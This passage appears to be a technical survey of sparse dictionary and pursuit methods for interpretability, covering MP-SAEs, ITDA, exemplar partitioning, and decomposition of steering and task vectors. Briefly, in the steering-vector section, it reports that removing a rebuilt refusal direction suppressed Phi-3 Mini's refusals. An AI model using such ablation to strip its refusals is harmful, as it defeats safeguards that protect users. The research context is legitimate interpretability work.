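Costa and colleagues trained their SAEs directly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, where the atoms are easy to inspect. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 they tried. With L0 fixed at 10, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other SAEs levelled off.

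The atoms that MP used most often looked like pen strokes. Those with the largest average coefficients looked like whole digits, and MP tended to pick them first. In one example, the first two atoms reproduced the outline of a zero and a stroke inside it, and later atoms refined the contour. The other SAEs did not have this division. The ReLU SAE's atoms mostly resembled whole digits, and the atoms of the remaining SAEs mostly resembled strokes.

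By design, MP tends to pick atoms with large coefficients first, so the order alone isn't evidence of a hierarchy. The early atoms' resemblance to whole digits is more informative, since nothing in the algorithm requires it. But strokes are parts of a digit, whereas a dog is a kind of animal, so success with the first kind of hierarchy doesn't imply success with the second.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and nonlinear features, not as a better SAE in general. It warns that MP-SAE may work poorly for flat, entangled or categorical concepts and may break down under extreme noise.

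### Atoms shared between images and text

Vision-language models such as CLIP map images and captions into the same space and place matching pairs close together. An SAE trained on both often learns separate image and text atoms for the same concept. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs with an L0 of 5 on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, using four such models. For each atom, it divided the average activation on images by the sum of the average activations on images and text. This score is near 1 for atoms that respond almost only to images and near 0 for atoms that respond almost only to text.

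Most atoms of the ordinary SAEs had scores near 0 or 1, while many MP-SAE atoms had scores in between. The proposed explanation is that early steps remove content specific to images or text, leaving the shared content for later steps.

Dhimoïla and colleagues chose matching pursuit (MP) as their encoder because it reconstructs activations well, and they ran it for a fixed number of steps to control L0. They also tried adding a penalty that encourages an image and its caption to have similar codes. The penalty is based on their assumption that a truly shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and in text.

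The table gives their results for CLIP. The smaller dictionaries had a target L0 of 20 and 8 times as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions. The larger ones had a target L0 of 50 and 64 times as many atoms as dimensions. The alignment ratio compares how much shared atoms contribute to the match between images and captions with how much single-modality atoms do. Single-modality atoms respond only to images or only to text. The last measure is how much retrieval accuracy fell when they removed the single-modality atoms.

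| Measure | Dictionary | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | MP | MP with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Smaller | 69% | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| Explained variance | Larger | 72% | 81% | 84% | 84% | 93% | 92% |
| Coherence | Smaller | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Coherence | Larger | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Alignment ratio | Smaller | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.98 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
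| Alignment ratio | Larger | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 1.13 | 2.69 |
| Accuracy lost | Smaller | 0.134 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy lost | Larger | −0.024 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.052 |

MP had the best reconstruction, but without the penalty it had the lowest alignment ratio in both settings. It also lost the most accuracy when its single-modality atoms were removed, so those atoms must have carried information that images and captions share. An MP-SAE may have many atoms that respond to both images and text, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* found, even if those atoms don't account for most of the match between images and text.

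A test on artificial data supports this. When the true concepts were identical in both modalities, plain MP explained at least 99% of the variance but learned false single-modality atoms. The average cosine similarity between its codes and the true ones was 0.29, and the penalty raised it to 0.52. When the concepts differed between modalities, the penalty made almost no difference.

The penalty raised the alignment ratio in all six vision-language models in the table. The ratio rose more than tenfold for the CLIP model and between 1.6 and 3.9 times for the other five. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the increase as more than tenfold, which is accurate only for CLIP.

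The resulting dictionaries were useful for editing embeddings. Removing the single-modality atoms nearly eliminated the usual gap between image and text embeddings, and lowered retrieval accuracy by at most about 0.02 on five of the six models. Restricting edits to shared atoms also helped with queries that combine an image and a text, such as an image of a ruby plus "is not red but blue" to find a sapphire. The edited queries stayed closer to the embeddings of real images. But the penalty was responsible for much of the clean separation between atoms, so these results don't show that MP is necessary.

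Dhimoïla and colleagues list greater computation as MP's main drawback and warn that it may learn duplicates of strong features to fit noise. The coherence of 0.99 is consistent with that warning. Their printed algorithm needs correcting before use because it overwrites an atom's coefficient when MP selects that atom again. Google DeepMind's pseudocode has the same error.

### Training on a language model

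Training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B give a more realistic idea of how much compute is needed. Each SAE had about 32,000 atoms and trained on 300 million tokens with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The table shows the settings of the three MP-SAEs.

| Stopping rule | Residual threshold | Maximum steps | Resulting L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 50 | 300 | about 85 |
| Variable | 30 | 400 | about 265 |
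| Fixed | 0 | 85 | 85 |

Training with a variable number of steps took around 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. With no threshold and no limit on the steps, it could take more than 100 hours. Training with a fixed 85 steps was more than three times as fast as training with a variable number at the same L0. The maximum number of steps explains this difference better than L0 does, since the variable version's maximum of 300 is about 3.5 times 85.

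All three MP-SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0. The version with a fixed number of atoms did slightly better than the variable one, although varying the number should help at equal average L0. This may be because the threshold was an absolute length, which gives more atoms to long activations whether or not they are complex. The fixed version is the better default because it is faster and has one fewer setting.

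None of the MP-SAEs had dead atoms, even without an extra loss term. This seems to conflict with the Kempner Institute's advice, but a much wider dictionary might still need the term. It makes sense to count dead atoms first and add the term only if there are any.

Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, gives the remaining settings:

- `max_iterations` limits the number of steps. If the user doesn't set it, it defaults to the dimension of the activation, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B.
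- `residual_threshold` is an absolute length, so a suitable value depends on the model and layer and may be 10 or even 50. If few activations reach the threshold during training, it is probably too low.
- `decoder_init_norm` must be 1.0, so that the atoms start at the right length.
- `apply_b_dec_to_input` controls whether the encoder subtracts the decoder bias. The original MP-SAE has no such bias, but Decode Research prefers to centre the activations.

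For a fixed number of steps, the guide says to set the threshold to 0 and `stop_on_duplicate_support` to `True`, but the loop can then stop as soon as a step adds no new atom. Setting `stop_on_duplicate_support` to `False` makes the loop run every step, as Overcomplete does.

#### When atoms become shorter than 1

Because SAELens doesn't fix the atoms' length, the atoms in the sparser MP-SAEs on Gemma became shorter than 1 during training. MP subtracts the atom multiplied by its inner product with the residual, so a step with an atom of length s removes a fraction s² of the residual's component in that direction. At a length of 0.9, the step removes 81% of the component. At 1.1 it removes 121%, which overshoots, and above √2 it increases the error.

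A shorter atom therefore makes MP take smaller steps. The residual is no longer perpendicular to the atom just picked, so MP can pick the same atom twice in a row. If the loop stops when the support stops changing, a repeated pick ends the loop early.

Training may shorten atoms because shorter atoms make MP take smaller steps, which can correct for overlap between atoms. In the four-atom example, MP gives d₁ a coefficient of 2.6 for the activation 2d₁ + d₂, which is 0.6 too much. With two steps, shortening d₁ slightly reduces the error, so gradient descent shortens it. When d₁ has length 0.877, MP's first step removes exactly two units in the direction of d₁. The residual is then d₂, which the second step removes completely.

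The correction works only for activations where the overlapping atoms occur together in the right proportions. If d₁ is active alone, the first step now leaves 23% of it behind. The shorter length is a compromise over the training data, so it could give wrong coefficients on unusual inputs even if it reflects real co-occurrence between features.

In its vision experiments, *From Flat to Hierarchical* capped the length of its atoms at 1 but let them be shorter. Its proof that the residual becomes perpendicular to the latest atom assumes a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the atoms to length 1 after every update makes this property hold. Rescaling them only after training changes the codes that MP finds, so the reconstruction error needs to be measured again.

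#### Whether the extra training is worthwhile

Decode Research classes MP-SAE as a research architecture and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAEs for most other purposes. It says MP-SAE is 10 to 100 times slower to train and use. Noroozi and colleagues add that MP-SAE's better reconstruction hasn't improved sparse probing, which tests how well a few atoms can detect a concept.

Their own design, the matched filter SAE, drops MP's loop. It learns a linear transformation of the activation, scores every atom once, and uses the same unit-length atoms to encode and decode. This amounts to the first step of non-negative MP, applied to all the atoms at once. It needs about as much computation as a TopK SAE, and it beat the available baseline SAEs on the SAEBench probing tasks for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Those baselines did not include an MP-SAE, but the result shows that an SAE can outperform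 them in probing without sequential selection.

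## Building a dictionary from recorded activations

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) uses a pursuit, as an MP-SAE does, but builds its dictionary without gradient descent. Its atoms are activations that the model produced on particular tokens, scaled to length 1. Building the dictionary can take only minutes, and researchers can directly compare dictionaries from different models. However, ITDA reconstructs activations less accurately than the best SAEs for language models, and its codes are hard to interpret beyond their largest coefficients.

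### How ITDA selects its atoms

Leask and colleagues build the dictionary as follows:

1. Start with the most common activations in the dataset, or with a random sample.
2. Take a new activation x and decompose it by pursuit, using the current dictionary and a fixed number of atoms.
3. Compute the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
4. If the error is above a threshold τ, scale x to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. Otherwise discard it.
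5. Go on to the next activation, and remove duplicates along the way. These can arise because the program works in batches, and two similar activations in one batch may both pass the test.

Each atom keeps a label, which is the prompt and token that produced it. The pursuit doesn't use the labels.

The paper is inconsistent about the pursuit in step 2. Its text and its listing of the solver use MP, but its listing of the training procedure says OMP. The choice can change the dictionary, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two perpendicular features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and produces three activations in this order:

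2f₁ + f₂ = (2, 1)

2f₁ = (2, 0)

f₂ = (0, 1)

The dictionary starts empty and the pursuit can take two steps. The first activation always gets in, as the atom a = (0.894, 0.447). The second then has an error of 0.8. If it gets in too, as the atom f₁, the third has an error of 0.64 with MP and zero with OMP. The final dictionary depends on the threshold:

| Threshold τ | Atoms with MP | Atoms with OMP |
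|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a | a |
| 0.7 | a, f₁ | a, f₁ |
| 0.5 | a, f₁, f₂ | a, f₁ |

A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error. The user therefore sets the error, which determines the dictionary size, whereas with an SAE the user fixes the size before training.

The order of the data also affects the dictionary. If 2f₁ and f₂ come first, a threshold of 0.5 gives exactly f₁ and f₂ with either algorithm, because the mixed activation can then be reconstructed without error. If the mixed activation comes first, it stays in the dictionary permanently. Leask and colleagues suspect that data order could be very important for language models, but didn't test this.

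The threshold is an absolute squared error, so the method is more likely to add long activations to the dictionary. MP never increases the error, so the method never adds an activation whose squared length is below τ, however unusual its direction. As printed, the method also subtracts no bias. If a common offset made up half the squared length of every activation, any two atoms would have an inner product of about 0.5 even if they had nothing else in common. The coherence bound would then guarantee recovery only when a single atom is active.

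A more basic limitation is that a feature gets its own atom only if some recorded activation contains little else. With OMP and a threshold of 0.5, the example's dictionary has no atom for f₂, and the code for f₂ alone is 2.236a − 2f₁. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes a looser version of the method, in which training can make each atom a weighted average of recorded activations. It proves that with non-negative coefficients, such a dictionary can reconstruct only non-negative combinations of the data, which is why the example needs the coefficient of −2. The main attraction of archetypal SAEs is that repeated training runs should give similar atoms, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this stability comes from how researchers initialise and measure them.

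### Cost and reconstruction

Leask and colleagues tested ITDA on two small Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B, using texts of up to 128 tokens. The dictionaries reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the comparison SAEs had trained on hundreds of millions. On Pythia, ITDA generally recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did much worse than the available SAEs. Since ITDA had already stopped improving, more data would probably not bring it level with those SAEs, though a lower threshold and a larger dictionary might.

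In the paper's GPT-2 small experiments, an ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average to train, and an SAE took two to eight hours on comparable hardware. That makes ITDA 15 to 60 times faster, which suggests a smaller speedup than the factor of 100 the paper gives. The saving in tokens may matter more for large models, where producing the activations itself takes a lot of compute.

Leask and colleagues also built dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, at a time when open-source SAEs existed only for models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used a million activations and a single consumer GPU. The GPU only had to build the dictionaries, because a separate tool had already collected the activations. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter version has 17,939 atoms.

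With this dictionary, 40 steps of plain MP on an 8,192-dimensional activation take about 11.8 billion operations. The model uses roughly 140 billion operations per token, so MP adds only about 8%.

Running a standard benchmark on models this large was too expensive, so the only evidence for the Llama dictionaries is a few examples. For smaller models, Leask and colleagues describe ITDA's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs in their introduction, but write in their discussion that recent SAEs such as TopK do better on both interpretability and reconstruction. They suggest ITDA for models too large for SAE training and for projects that need many dictionaries, such as one for every checkpoint of a training run. They don't recommend replacing SAEs where good ones already exist.

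### Reading a code made of recorded activations

One of the published decompositions is of an activation from a medical abstract that begins "Robot-assisted laparoscopic renal artery aneurysm repair". The activation comes from the abstract's 30th token, the word "clinical", at layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table describes some of the atoms by the texts they came from.

| Rank | Coefficient | Source of the atom |
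|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.07 | A report on removing dental implants, with "two clinical cases" |
| 2 | 3.77 | A text about lack of response to a drug |
| 3 | 3.07 | "Clinical comparison" of two kinds of imaging equipment |
| 6 | 1.78 | A text about deaths from coronary artery disease |
| 9 | 1.30 | A question about Python code that always returns None |
| 14 | 0.85 | A text about a LEGO set based on the cartoon *Adventure Time* |
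| 16 | 0.82 | A description of a hearty baked meal |

The first few atoms give a fair idea of the token and its context. The Python, LEGO and food atoms look irrelevant. They may share something less obvious with the target, such as grammar or position in the sentence, because a recorded activation contains everything the model represented at that token. They may also correct for earlier picks, by cancelling whatever the first atom brought in that is specific to dental implants. The labels don't show which explanation is right.

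The list is also incomplete. Leask and colleagues decomposed the activation with an L0 of 40, but the list contains only 24 atoms, the smallest with a coefficient of 0.61. They left out every coefficient below 0.0001, including all negative ones. If the pursuit used 40 different atoms, most of the other 16 probably had negative coefficients. The two other published decompositions have 23 atoms each.

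Negative coefficients are hard to interpret. One atom comes from the word "How" at the start of a headline. Its coefficient is 4.33 on texts that begin "Q:How", but −3.6 on a sentence about a detox, which has no obvious connection to the absence of "How". Leask and colleagues call large negative coefficients exceptionally rare, at 0.000743% of the total. That is about one for every seven or eight tokens if the total includes zeros, or one for every 3,400 or so if it doesn't. They also find small coefficients of either sign hard to interpret, as small positive ones are in SAEs.

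An atom's label can mislead even when its coefficient is large. Of the three atoms Leask and colleagues picked as illustrations, two match their labels. "How" responds to "How", and "surprising" responds to expressions of surprise. The third comes from the token "a" in an advertisement for homework help, but it responds most strongly to offers of help, especially with homework.

The evidence for the homework interpretation also has a weakness. The paper lists five texts on which this atom's coefficient is above 2, and two of them repeat the wording of the advertisement the atom came from. A third is a software text with the phrase "libraries that a) do not change frequently", where the token may matter after all. An ITDA label is therefore a useful first guess, but checking it requires texts from other documents.

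### Comparing models by dictionary overlap

Two language models can represent the same information in different directions, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. An atom from one model's SAE therefore can't be compared directly with an atom from the other's. ITDA avoids this problem because its labels refer to text. If two models have processed the same dataset, we can count how many prompt–token pairs their dictionaries share:

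overlap = (labels in both dictionaries) / (labels in at least one)

For example, two dictionaries with 1,000 atoms each and 700 labels in common have an overlap of 700/1,300, or 0.54. This ratio is called the Jaccard index.

A simple case shows why the overlap should reflect similarity. If one model's activations are an exact rotation of the other's, every inner product is the same in both. The pursuit then makes the same picks with the same errors, the same tokens exceed the threshold, and the overlap is 1. If one model's activations are also twice as long, its threshold has to be four times as high for the overlap to stay at 1.

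Leask and colleagues tested the measure on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different starting weights. For every layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. The other measures they tested included SVCCA and linear CKA, two standard ways of comparing sets of activations, and relative representations, which describe each activation by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs. Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations in 2022, and their method inspired ITDA.

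| Measure | Correct matches, GPT-2 small | Correct matches, GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA overlap | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On GPT-2 small, the lead over relative representations is negligible. Five copies with 12 layers each allow 240 matches between different copies, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to two or three matches. The lead on GPT-2 medium is substantial.

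The overlap was also higher between copies of the same size. With the dictionaries of all layers combined, it was 0.56 to 0.59, compared with 0.46 to 0.47 between copies of different sizes. For dictionaries of equal size, that means sharing about 73% of labels instead of 63%. In a third test, on Pythia models, Leask and colleagues compared checkpoints from training with the final model. The overlap for the first two layers approached 1 in the last third of training, while the later layers kept changing. Earlier work with SVCCA had also found that early layers settle first.

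These comparisons measure how similar two models are overall. Leask and colleagues hope that ITDA can also show what fine-tuning has changed in a model, such as an increase in sycophancy, but they haven't tried it. The overlap would be a crude tool for this, since a label may be missing from one dictionary only because a very similar activation was added first.

### ITDA on images and a related clustering method

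In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied ITDA to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, using gradient pursuit as the solver. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs, the reverse of the result on language models. However, the SAEs had trained on only 30 million tokens, and on activations normalised differently, so the comparison may understate what SAEs can do.

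Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both methods, but ITDA's atoms typically responded to general properties such as colours and textures, while the SAEs' typically responded to objects such as hats and faces. ITDA's atoms also covered fewer pixels of the things they responded to.

Shabalin and colleagues tried three changes to the method. They limited how many atoms could enter the dictionary early on, added the residual instead of the whole activation, and merged similar atoms by clustering at the end. None significantly improved the reconstruction for a given dictionary size. Adding the residual can still produce mixed atoms. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the second activation's residual is (0.4, −0.8), which is another mixture.

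*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) also builds its dictionary from recorded activations, called exemplars, adding a new one whenever an activation is too far from all the existing ones. It then assigns each activation to its nearest exemplar instead of using a pursuit to write it as a sum of atoms. An activation for a French colour word might be assigned to an exemplar for French colour words, with no separate atoms for "French" and "colour". A pursuit can in principle separate the two if the dictionary contains suitable atoms.

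Exemplar partitioning has a less strict way to compare models. The prompt behind an exemplar in the first model is run through the second model to find the region it falls into, and the prompt behind that region's exemplar is then run through the first model. The two regions match if this second prompt falls into the original region, so they can match even when their exemplars come from different prompts. Between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of Gemma's regions matched, averaged over all pairs of layers.

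Another of Rumbelow's results is relevant to ITDA, because both methods rely on single recorded activations. When one region was used to detect a concept, the average of the region's members did better than its exemplar at all five dictionary sizes. With 5,796 regions, averages scored 0.937 and exemplars 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single activation apparently contains a lot of information specific to its prompt.

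Rumbelow also tested the effect of data order by shuffling the data five times and matching up the regions from the different runs. Among the fifth of regions that should be most stable, those with many closely aligned members, the averages had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 between runs. For the least stable fifth, it was 0.59 to 0.62. Running the same test on ITDA would show which atoms depend on the order of the activations.

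## Decomposing steering vectors, embeddings and model components

A pursuit needs only a vector and a dictionary, and the vector doesn't have to be the activation for one token or image patch. Researchers have also applied pursuit to these vectors:

| Vector | Dictionary | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| A direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations | An SAE's decoder | Gradient pursuit |
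| The embedding of a word or phrase | Embeddings of related concepts | OMP, keeping only the residual |
| A desired change in a model's output | Predicted effects of possible interventions | A variant of OMP |
| The outputs of one attention head on many prompts | The model's vocabulary | OMP for many vectors at once |

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One common method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer. One answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference between their activations:

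v = average of (x⁺ − x⁻)

The obvious way to find out what a steering vector contains is to run an SAE's encoder on it. Conmy and Nanda tried this on GPT-2 XL in *Activation Steering with SAEs* and found a single atom for anger that steered better than an existing anger vector. For a vector about weddings, they could interpret only part of the decomposition, and the reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original.

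In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explain why the encoder is unreliable for decomposing steering vectors. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. The vector was much shorter than ordinary activations, so the encoder's fixed offsets influenced the code more than the vector did. When they encoded a vector of zeros as a test, its strongest atom had a coefficient of 89, compared with 95 for the steering vector, and four of the top five atoms were the same.

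Scaling up the steering vector doesn't solve this. Activations have some components that are present for every prompt, and the encoder's offsets compensate for them. Subtracting one activation from another removes these components, and scaling the difference can't restore them.

The other problem is the sign of the coefficients. If x⁺ = b + Dz⁺ and x⁻ = b + Dz⁻, then:

x⁺ − x⁻ = D(z⁺ − z⁻)

Even if both codes are non-negative, their difference usually has negative entries. Of the atoms that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. These atoms should have negative coefficients, but an SAE's encoder gives them zero.

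Pursuit avoids the first problem because it doesn't use the encoder. The decoder bias b also cancels in the equation, so pursuit should start from v, not v − b.

The second problem remains if the solver allows only non-negative coefficients, as Google DeepMind's gradient pursuit does. Mayne and colleagues found two features with a cosine of −0.82, one of which was strongly active on the prompts without the behaviour. If two atoms have that cosine and the steering vector is the negative of the first, a non-negative pursuit can't use the first atom. It picks the second with a coefficient of 0.82 and leaves 33% of the energy unexplained. A reader would conclude that the vector adds the second concept, when it removes the first.

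Signed OMP gives the right answer in this example, but if the cosine were closer to −1, both readings would fit almost equally well. The original prompts can then help decide between them. In the real case, the second feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt, which suggests that the vector was suppressing the first feature.

Mayne and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by encoding each prompt's activations separately and subtracting the codes. The SAE then encodes only ordinary activations, and the subtraction can produce negative coefficients, but each difference includes the errors of two reconstructions.

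An experiment on the language model Phi-3 Mini suggests that the methods can lead to the same atoms. Researchers used gradient pursuit to rebuild a direction for refusing harmful requests from two atoms, both apparently related to refusal. FISTA and the subtraction of average codes led to the same two. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original. The evaluation used only 100 samples, though, and the researchers could not find a sparse combination that reproduced a sycophancy vector on Gemma models.

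*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) allows negative coefficients from the start. It uses orthogonal least squares, which, unlike OMP, chooses the atom that lowers the error most after the refit. It builds steering directions for networks that choose actions, using a dictionary of 192 atoms. The paper notes that good steering by a combination of atoms doesn't show that any single atom represents one meaningful concept.

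### Task vectors

A language model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it continues with "slow". Averaging the activations at the arrows over many such prompts gives a task vector. Adding this vector to the activations for the prompt "fast →" makes the model more likely to answer "slow" without any examples.

A task vector is an average of activations rather than a difference, so b doesn't cancel and has to be subtracted before the pursuit. The average also contains every atom that was active on any of the prompts, which makes its code less sparse than that of a typical activation.

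Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, decomposed task vectors from Gemma 1 2B. The sparse autoencoder's encoder returned more than 10 atoms on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and its reconstruction affected the model noticeably less than the original vector did. Inference-time optimization (ITO) with 5 or 20 atoms didn't preserve the effect either.

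An earlier post by some of the same researchers, *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, suggests why. In some of its examples from Phi-3 Mini, roughly the first 30 atoms that gradient pursuit would pick were dense (active on a large share of all tokens). Pursuit picks the atoms that explain the most energy, and the part of the vector that specifies the task can be small. Suppose a task vector consists of 30 dense atoms with coefficients of 2 and one task atom with a coefficient of 1, all perpendicular. After 20 picks, the pursuit has explained 66% of the energy but hasn't picked the task atom.

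Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore replaced the squared error with the model's own loss. Their method, task vector cleaning, starts from the encoder's code θ. It adds the vector rebuilt from θ to the activations for prompts without examples, and uses gradient descent to minimise:

(loss on the correct answers) + λ‖θ‖₁

Across several Gemma models and SAEs, this removed 50 to 80% of the active atoms while preserving the vector's effect. Many of the remaining atoms were easy to interpret. For example, an atom for antonyms is active on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Tasks that translate from English shared a general atom for translating into a foreign language, and each also had atoms for its particular language.

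Unlike pursuit, cleaning selects atoms that make the model perform the task, which aren't necessarily the atoms that make up the original vector. In one test, a cleaned vector for translating single words also worked better than the original on whole sentences, so the optimisation had changed what the vector does. The researchers rate the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. They also found that removing the dense atoms that survived cleaning significantly hurt performance, so not all dense atoms are clutter.

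### Removing distractors from a text embedding

CLIP and similar models place texts and images in the same space, so researchers can compare a text's vector, or embedding, with parts of an image. This produces a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the regions that match the text. These maps often highlight the wrong object. For example, a search for "cat" in a picture of a dog may highlight the dog.

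*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlap between text embeddings. The embeddings of the 1,000 ImageNet class names had an average pairwise cosine of 0.59, and no pair was below 0.09. If the saliency map depends linearly on the text embedding, the map for "cat" contains the map for "dog" multiplied by the cosine between the two embeddings.

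Their method, orthogonal semantic projection, removes the overlap with OMP:

1. List concepts that might be confused with the target. In the main version, a language model proposes 40: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scenes, and 10 that are more general or more specific than the target.
2. Discard any concept whose embedding is too close to the target's, because removing it would remove the target's own meaning.
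3. Run OMP on the target's embedding with the remaining embeddings as atoms.
4. Discard the code, scale the residual to length 1, and use it in place of the target's embedding.

Here the residual is the result, whereas the other uses of OMP so far take the code as the result and treat the residual as the error. The method works because OMP's residual is orthogonal to every atom it has picked.

A two-dimensional example has the target (0.6, 0.8) and a single distractor, (1, 0). The residual is (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling. If a region's saliency is its inner product with the text embedding, the saliency of a region that shows only the distractor falls from 0.6 to 0. The saliency of a region that shows the target also falls, from 1 to 0.8, because removing what the target shares with the distractor also removes some of the target's own content. A second distractor in a different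 direction would leave no residual, so the number of picks has to stay small compared with the dimension of the space.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested four saliency methods on both CLIP and SigLIP, and a fifth on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They measured how well the maps' scores separate concepts that are present from those that are absent, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average rose from 70.7 to 75.5, and all nine combinations of method and model improved, by between 0.3 and 15 points. In a study with 200 people, the new maps also made it easier to identify the model's target concept.

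The results for absent concepts alone are weaker. Their maps should overlap less with the object in the picture, but the average overlap barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.3%, and it rose in four of the nine combinations. For concepts that were present, the average rose from 48.2% to 51.6%, so most of the gain by this measure came from better maps of real objects rather than from suppressing false ones. The mathematical guarantee covers only the distractors that OMP picked, and it holds only if the saliency map is linear in the text embedding.

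### Choosing interventions

Steering usually changes activations in one place. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asks which few places to change, and by how much, to produce a desired change in the output. Each candidate intervention adds a fixed direction at one site in the model, such as the output of one attention head.

Driver-OMP treats this choice as a sparse approximation problem. The vector to decompose, q, lists the desired change in the output for each prompt. For each candidate, the atom g lists how fast the output would change on each prompt if the intervention were switched on slightly, which the model's gradients supply. A code then says which interventions to combine and how strongly. At each step, Driver-OMP picks the candidate with the highest score:

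⟨g, r⟩² / ((‖g‖² + λw)(c + η))

Here r is the part of q still unexplained, w is the average squared size of the change the intervention makes to the activations, c is a penalty the user assigns, and λ and η are constants. When λ = 0 and the penalties are equal, the scores rank candidates as OMP does when atoms differ in length. After each pick, the algorithm refits the strengths of all the chosen interventions.

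Zhang treats the result as a proposal to test in the model, for two reasons. The effects of different interventions are often highly correlated, so the recovery guarantees for OMP don't apply. The atoms also describe only very small interventions, and the error in their predictions can grow with the square of the intervention's strength. The full procedure therefore runs the model with the chosen interventions and accepts them only if the remaining error, the effect on unrelated prompts, and the size of the change to the activations are all within set limits.

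The table shows the remaining error for up to eight interventions, tested on the same prompts used to choose them. An error of 0 means the output changed exactly as requested, and 1 is the error with no intervention. In the first task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. In the other two, Qwen3-4B answers multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Names | Humanities questions | Science questions |
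|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Highest scores in a single pass | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Greedy search that tests candidates in the model | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

Zhang's other method, Coverage-Driver, favours interventions that help on many prompts. Driver-OMP was slightly better than single-pass selection, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The search that tested candidates in the model did best on all three tasks, which supports the decision not to rely on the linear predictions alone.

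Driver-OMP no longer outperformed single-pass selection on new multiple-choice questions. When a controller adjusted the overall strength to reach a series of target values, Driver-OMP reached 77 of 96 targets, compared with 92 for single-pass selection. Both methods relied on directions computed by comparing each test question with a modified copy of itself. With directions fixed in advance, each reached only about 16 targets.

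Another test kept the chosen sites but refitted the strengths on new questions. This recovered about 99% of the desired change, compared with about 75% for random sites. With everything fixed in advance, Driver-OMP recovered about 2%. The interventions for multiple-choice questions also changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by much more than the limit Zhang had set, although these versions of the algorithm had no penalty for such side effects.

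### Reading attention heads through the vocabulary

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Each layer has several, and each head adds its own output vector to the activation. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) decomposes these outputs using the model's unembedding matrix as the dictionary. The model uses this matrix at the last layer to score possible next tokens. The matrix has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, so each atom is labeled with a token.

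To describe a head in general, they need the same few atoms for all its outputs, so they use simultaneous OMP. If rᵢ is the residual for the ith prompt, the algorithm picks the token j with the largest total:

|⟨r₁, aⱼ⟩| + |⟨r₂, aⱼ⟩| + … + |⟨rₙ, aⱼ⟩|

It then refits the coefficients for each prompt separately and repeats. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which includes this work as a chapter, relates it to TextSpan, an earlier method for describing the parts of CLIP with text.

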